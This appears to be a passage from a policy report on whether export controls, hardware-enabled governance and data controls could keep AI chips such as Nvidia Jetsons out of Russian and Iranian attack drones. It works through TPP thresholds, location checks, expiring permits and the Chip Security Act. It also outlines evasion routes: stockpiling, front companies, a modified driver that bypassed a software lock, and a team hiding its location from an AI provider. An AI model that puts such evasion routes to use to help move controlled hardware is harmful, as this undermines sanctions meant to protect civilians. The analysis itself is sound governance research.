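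The plaintiffs replied that federal rules already require companies to know their customers and look for warning signs, so a jury could decide whether the companies had taken ordinary care. When Fitzwater asked how anyone would know what ordinary care was, their lawyer answered, "Expert testimony and common sense." They also argued that Texas courts pause the filing deadline during a war. The deadline may not affect every plaintiff. If the hospital was Okhmatdyt in Kyiv, which a Russian missile hit in July 2024, that suit was filed well within the two-year limit.

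Fitzwater said he would rule in the following weeks, and it is unclear what he decided. If the case continues, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal sales records, whereas CAR can only ask for them. Those records might show which distributors the companies had doubts about and how the companies responded. Without such evidence, causation will be hard to prove, because many of the parts carry no serial number and the explosion may have destroyed the relevant ones.

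In *Kovalenko v. Ubiquiti*, filed in New York in 2026, Ukrainian civilians accuse the networking company Ubiquiti of supplying communications equipment for Russia's battlefield command network, according to *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*, a note by the law firm Littler. TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine* reports that the equipment includes long-range wireless bridges, which the plaintiffs call a key part of the Russian drone campaign. A wireless bridge on the ground can survive an attack that destroys a chip in a warhead, but the plaintiffs still have to connect it to the drones that injured them or drove them from their homes.

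## Chip thresholds and controls built into hardware

The Common High Priority List covers goods by type, regardless of speed, while American controls on AI chips depend on speed. Speed thresholds make no difference to direct sales to Russia, Iran or North Korea, because exporters need a licence to send those countries even a $249 Jetson kit, and the US government would almost never grant one. The thresholds matter in the third countries where diversion begins. A trader in Tashkent or a robotics firm in Shenzhen can normally buy a slow AI chip without a licence but needs one for a fast chip. Washington could lower the threshold to cover the computers found in drones, or it could require chips that stay under some control after the sale.

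### How the score works

US rules put AI chips in entry 3A090 of the American control list, mainly according to their total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the basic step in running a neural network. Data sheets usually count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip advertised at 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 50 × 8 = 400.

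Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes makes different number formats comparable. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gives the speed of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, as 156 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones. Multiplying the trillions of operations by the bit length gives 4,992 in both cases. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

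The US formula uses a chip's dense rate, its speed when it skips no numbers. Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" rate, which is nominally twice as high because the chip skips numbers in a trained network that developers have set to zero. An exporter therefore has to halve many of Nvidia's advertised figures before using the formula.

The rules also use performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could get round the threshold by combining many small, efficient chips.

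| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Higher (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Higher (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The two levels date from October 2023, when a rule in the Federal Register (2023) replaced an older, more complicated paragraph. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, which summarizes a later amendment, lists the same scores of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600.

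In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) kept the formula but relaxed its licensing policy for China and Macau. It now reviews licence applications case by case for chips, such as Nvidia's H200, with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. In August 2026 applicants still had to state the total TPP of each item, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the regulations. BIS generally limits a licence for the most tightly controlled chips to the quantity on the purchase order.

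### What the computers in drones score

The table gives scores at the dense rate. For the Rockchip processor it treats the maker's rating as dense.

| Chip or module | Trillion operations per second | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson TX2, in early Lancets | 1.3 | 16 | 21 |
| Rockchip RK3588, a Chinese alternative | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Jetson Orin Nano kit, after Nvidia's software update | 33 | 8 | 264 |
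| Jetson Orin NX, fastest version, as launched | 50 | 8 | 400 |
| The same Orin NX after the update | 78 | 8 | 624 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 138 | 8 | 1,104 |
| Jetson T5000, of the Thor generation that followed Orin | 1,035 | 4 | 4,140 |
| A100, data centre | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |
| H200, data centre | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| B200 (Blackwell), data centre | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |

None of the Orins comes near the threshold. The T5000 comes close but stays below it because the rule counts dense operations. Nvidia advertises the module at 2,070 trillion sparse 4-bit operations per second, which would give a score of 8,280 if sparse operations counted. The T5000 costs about $3,000 and can draw up to 130 watts, so it suits a humanoid robot or an expensive missile better than a foam drone.

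Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued that chip controls could not stop autonomous weapons. The present threshold is far too high to affect drones, as they argued, but they overestimated the gap. They took the specifications that the American company Shield AI lists for its V-Bat drone, which match Nvidia's Orin NX, and compared the chip's 100 trillion operations per second with a threshold of 4,800 trillion, concluding that the threshold was more than 48 times higher. But 4,800 is a score, equal to 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 100 trillion is the chip's sparse rate, which is double the dense rate that should be compared with it. The threshold was therefore 12 times the Orin NX's rate, and an Nvidia update has since narrowed the gap to about eight times.

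### Chips not meant for data centres

The thresholds are looser for chips that companies do not design or market for data centres, which fall under 3A090 only if they score 4,800 or more. This exemption covers all Jetsons, because Nvidia sells them for robots. Without it, exporting the T5000 to China would require a licence, because at its score its density is at least 1.6 unless the chip is larger than about 2,600 square millimetres. That is roughly three times the largest chip that factories can normally print in one piece.

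The exemption mainly helps buyers of gaming cards, and Nvidia has designed products to fit it. Its RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, so the 2023 rule covered it. Nvidia then made a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700. It did the same for data centres with the H20, which scores about 2,370, just below the 2,400 threshold that applied at its density. Gupta and colleagues found that the Chinese company Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model of 2024, on H20s.

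A rule based on marketing cannot distinguish a module that steers a drone from one that sorts parcels, because they are the same product. If Washington set a new threshold for robotics modules, makers would probably sell one that scored just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20 and the 4090 D.

### Lowering the threshold

BIS would have to lower the threshold to 624 or below and remove the exemption to cover the Orin NX, the type of module HotHardware identified in the S-71M missile. It would have to lower the threshold to about 260 to cover the Orin Nano kit in the MS001 Shahed, or to 160 if it used the kit's original speed.

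A threshold of 260 would also cover many new laptops. Microsoft requires the AI processor in its Copilot+ laptops to do at least 40 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits gives a score of 320. A mid-range gaming card such as the RTX 4060 scores nearly 1,000. The threshold would still miss the Rockchip processor and the TX2. A small detector needs half a trillion operations per second, which at 16 bits gives a score of 8. Since real software uses only part of a chip's rated speed, a score of about 20 is a more realistic minimum, and nearly every recent smartphone exceeds it. So no threshold could separate chips that can guide a drone from those in ordinary consumer electronics.

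A threshold between 300 and 600 could still deprive drone makers of the most convenient modules, but it would burden universities and manufacturers of farm machines, warehouse robots and medical devices. BIS has handled around 40,000 licence applications a year recently. If customers in the affected countries bought 500,000 Jetsons a year in orders of ten, their 50,000 applications would more than double the bureau's caseload. A start-up that needed five modules might wait months for a licence, while a front company could prepare its paperwork before ordering.

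A lower threshold would also reduce Nvidia's sales, because it would hit products such as gaming cards and Jetsons. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, yet made $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

The buyers could respond in several ways. Gupta and colleagues describe how Chinese AI companies stockpiled chips before each new restriction, bought through subsidiaries that were not on US lists, used black-market sellers and rented computers abroad. Stockpiling Jetsons would be particularly easy. If Russia launches 50 V2Us a day, it needs about 18,000 modules a year, which would cost less than $5 million at the Orin Nano kit's list price. A drone maker could buy a year's supply between the announcement of a rule and the date it took effect. Later it could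 switch to a Chinese processor, which would probably take some months of redesign, or put two weaker boards in each drone, one for navigation and one for recognising targets.

Washington also has some control over the factories that make the Chinese processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected a rule that requires chip factories outside the United States to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless the designer or the packaging company meets certain conditions. Since April 2026 designers have had to apply for approved status, according to PolicyRisk. A factory can also clear a chip if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Orin has roughly 20 billion, so a Chinese designer who is not under sanctions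 could still have a similar chip made in Taiwan or South Korea. Lowering the transistor limit would do more to slow the substitutes than lowering the threshold for sales, but it could also affect phones, since the main chip in a recent high-end phone has about as many transistors as the Orin.

### Checking where a chip is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated the technical readiness of 20 ways to control AI hardware. Most of the research behind them assumes a data-centre chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars and stays connected in a known building. The computer in an AI Molniya drone costs a few hundred dollars, has no radio and is destroyed on impact.

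Location checks are the hardware control closest to use. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal can travel faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 km of the server. A chip in Moscow would need at least about 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Dubai, about 3,700 km away. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key. Someone who extracted the key could reply from another location, so the check depends on how well the chip protects it.

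A late response proves little, since a slow network also causes delay, and a missing response is useful evidence only if chips with honest owners normally respond. An H100 in a data centre that stops responding is a good reason for an inspection. An unresponsive Jetson is weaker evidence, because many civilian robots never go online. Suppose a million Jetson modules are in legitimate use, a third of them offline, and another 15,000 are in Russian drones. Only about 4 percent of the unresponsive modules would be in drones, and an investigator would have no way to pick them out.

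Nvidia could instead require each module to contact a server once before first use, as many phones do. This would not stop diversion, because a trader could activate the modules in Hong Kong and then send them to Russia. It would, however, help investigators trace components. If Ukrainian examiners found a module with a readable serial number, the activation record would show when and roughly where someone first switched it on. That point may be several sales closer to the weapon than the last one in Nvidia's own records.

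### Permission that runs out

Periodic authorisation makes a chip slow down or stop unless it receives a fresh digital permit. Ansari describes a proposal by RAND researchers in which a processor without a valid permit would fall to 1 percent of its normal speed. The researcher James Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of locks across a chip, each controlling a part of the circuitry that the chip needs to work. Each lock takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use at most half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

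This approach suits an offline device better, because a chip that receives no new permit eventually stops. The device does not need a radio, since a technician could load the permit from a memory stick. However, a drone needs its computer for much less time than a civilian robot does. In Petrie's design, each lock has an allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates. An allowance that covered a warehouse robot's eight-hour shift would also cover several one-hour V2U flights, and each V2U makes only one. Modules in storage would use none of their allowance.

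A permit with an expiry date would be harder to get round. The module would need a protected clock with its own battery, or the buyer could stop the clock by switching off the power. A drone factory with old stock would also have to keep requesting new permits through its supplier. Once examiners matched a wrecked module to a customer, Nvidia could refuse to renew permits for that customer's other modules. A factory holding two months' supply at 1,500 a month would lose the use of up to 3,000 modules, or lose time finding another source of permits. Some parts reach a wreck about three months after manufacture, so permits would have to last well under three months to expire before a fast supply line could use the modules.

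Civilian owners would bear much of the burden. A farm robot in a field without a signal might stop mid-harvest because nobody had renewed its permit. Foreign governments might also object that Washington could switch off their factories, an objection Ansari considers the main obstacle to remote disabling. Customers who shared that concern would have a reason to buy Chinese modules. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would still need 18 months to four years to develop a system that measures a chip's use, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Every Jetson sold by then would still work without a permit.

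### Protecting the chip from its owner

Both kinds of control depend on tamper protection, because they fail if the owner can read the secret key or remove the lock. Designers have proposed a sealed enclosure that erases its secrets or permanently disables the chip when someone opens it. Ansari argues that governments should not expect to make such hardware impossible to break, and that a better standard is the one used in nuclear inspection, where a seal shows the inspector that someone has interfered.

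That standard works only if an inspector returns to check the hardware. The first outsider to examine a drone's computer is usually a Ukrainian specialist working on the wreckage. Attackers can also practise on cheap samples, since fifty Orin Nano kits cost about $12,500 and a method that works on one would probably work on the rest. Gupta and colleagues give an example of how quickly a software lock can be bypassed. Nvidia had disabled direct communication between RTX 4090 cards in its driver software, and in June 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp published a modified driver that restored it.

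Small devices also have a poor security record. Ansari cites continued flaws in systems built on TrustZone, the protected mode of the Arm processors in phones and many embedded computers, and warns that security designed for data centres may not carry over to small devices. The Orin's main processor uses an Arm design.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the example of protection that adds 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a data-centre chip. Five percent of a $30,000 processor is $1,500, enough to buy six Orin Nano kits. A Jetson maker could spend only a small fraction of that on protecting each device. Aarne and Petrie designed their system for the most powerful chips and accept that people could still get small amounts of computing power outside it.

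### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on chip location, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would not apply to Jetsons. It covers chips and computers in the 3A090 entry and a few related entries, so it excludes chips below the thresholds. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to track chips after their sale and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He now co-sponsors the act, which concentrates on tracking.

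The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Republican, offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on every covered chip that leaves the United States. Periodic inspections, a trusted operator's statements that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks by signal would all qualify.

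The department could not use the text to require a kill switch, a mechanism that restricts a chip to one area, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The text also excludes chips and computers that companies do not design or market for AI data centres. The Jetson, already below BIS's thresholds, would therefore remain excluded even if BIS lowered them. Congress has thus left out expiring permits, the only approach discussed here that might affect an offline module.

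The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the location-check requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could do the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that Nvidia has called software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100s.

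Rehman (2026), a supporter of the bill who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections would be "periodic" instead of random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The original bill would have required the mechanisms within 180 days instead of a year.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed three chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the leaders of both houses needed to put them in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The measures were not yet law as of 5 December. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese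 companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Another, the MATCH Act, deals with chip-making equipment.

On 30 November, Nvidia said that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing would have to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for US government audits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The software could help show where such data-centre machines end up, but it would not help trace shipments of Jetson modules.

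### Controlling the training data

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would control military data sets and the models trained on them instead of chips, leaving civilian hardware and AI research largely unrestricted. They expect the quality and range of those data sets to limit how well autonomous weapons work more than computing power does.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, also favour data controls. They argue that AI systems consist of familiar software and hardware, so any control on those parts also affects ordinary computing. What a system has learned distinguishes it from others. US export law already covers some technical data, and the munitions list may already include data for certain AI weapons. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest broader limits on sharing and selling data for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and the search for targets.

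The drone cases partly support this argument, because free detectors come without military categories. Thousands of labelled thermal images of tanks, taken from drone height in every season, are hard to collect, and an army that has them can keep them secret. Camouflage and decoys defeated almost every AI-written guidance program in the 2026 tests, which also suggests that good data would be valuable, since a detector can learn to handle such tricks only if its training data includes them.

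Data is far easier to smuggle than chips. Ten thousand pictures of half a megabyte each take up 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, and a trained object-detection model is far smaller. Countries at war can also take their own pictures, as Russia does over Ukraine every day.

Much of the useful training data is not military. A developer could collect pictures of propane tanks, the Molniya's reported targets, from ordinary street photographs. A control list that named images of battle tanks and missile launchers would have missed them. Some detectors released since 2023 can look for an object described in words because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of captioned pictures or more. These models are free and may recognise a common vehicle without a special training set, but they run more slowly on a small computer.

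Khlaaf and colleagues point out a related problem with their own proposal. Developers have trained commercial AI models on large amounts of personal information, which could help an army identify and find people. Keeping a model's parameters secret offers limited protection, because anyone with access to the model can sometimes extract parts of its training data by querying it. The researchers conclude that governments may have to separate military systems and personal data from commercial models. That would address surveillance and target lists but would do little about drones that look for trucks.

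Recent images of the ground, which visual navigation needs wherever fighting has changed the terrain, are more promising to control. Commercial satellite companies know their customers and can refuse to sell recent, detailed images of a city at war to a new buyer with no clear purpose. Russia has its own satellites and reconnaissance drones, so it would lose little. Iran and North Korea have far fewer satellites and would depend more on outside suppliers, at least for targets beyond the range of their reconnaissance drones.

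### What controls on computing power can still do

Controls on data-centre chips are much better suited to large AI systems. According to Ansari, governments can control large-scale computing because they can detect it, deny people access to it and measure it. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, as much as 6,000 drone computers running continuously at 25 watts each. An inspector can find a building that draws that much power, whereas adapting a detector takes under an hour on a gaming card at home.

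In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium. They want governments to know where every high-end chip is, so that terrorist groups and small pariah states cannot gather enough of them for the most dangerous uses. The comparison holds for uses that need thousands of chips but is much weaker for a drone, which needs only one slow chip.

A single leak of data-centre chips can be large relative to a country's entire computing capacity. Russia's AI strategy put national capacity at 0.073 exaflops. The 998 H100 servers that an Indian company shipped there would contain nearly 8,000 processors if each had eight, as the price suggests. Together they could perform about 7.9 exaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, or about 0.27 in the 64-bit arithmetic used to rank supercomputers. That would be roughly four to a hundred times the declared national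 capacity, depending on which format the strategy uses. It is unknown whether the Russian armed forces have access to any of these machines.

The controls most limit the training of the largest models. If those 8,000 processors ran real software at a third of their rated speed, they could train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks. A model needing 10²⁷ operations, which is probably near the scale of the largest recent training runs, would take them about 12 years. Russia would need far more smuggled chips to build such a model itself, and that many would be much harder to hide.

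Running a model that others have trained takes far less computing power than training one. If an army used a large model to examine one image a second from each of 2,000 reconnaissance drones flying eight hours a day, it would process about 58 million images a day. At 10¹⁴ operations per image, roughly 200 H100s could do the work, again at a third of their rated speed. That is about a fortieth of the Indian shipment. The system could find targets along the whole front and pass them to operators, which might matter more than putting a better computer in each drone.

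Khlaaf and colleagues add that some of the most consequential military AI is not large. They cite Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that helped choose targets in Gaza and are not general-purpose models. A threshold on training very large models would miss such software. Export controls would still make the data-centre hardware it runs on more expensive and harder to get in Russia, Iran or North Korea, but a state that needs only a few hundred processors has a good chance of finding them.

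Cloud companies are another point of control, because a sanctioned customer can rent chips in another country. Ansari describes proposals for these companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Such checks do not depend on a speed threshold, so they could in principle catch a small military project. But adapting a detector can take 40 minutes, and the provider may earn less than a dollar from it, too little to pay for a proper investigation. A team like DronDoc, which hid its location from Anthropic, could probably hide it from a cloud company too. Identity checks are more practical for customers who rent hundreds of processors for weeks, because the provider earns enough to investigate them properly.
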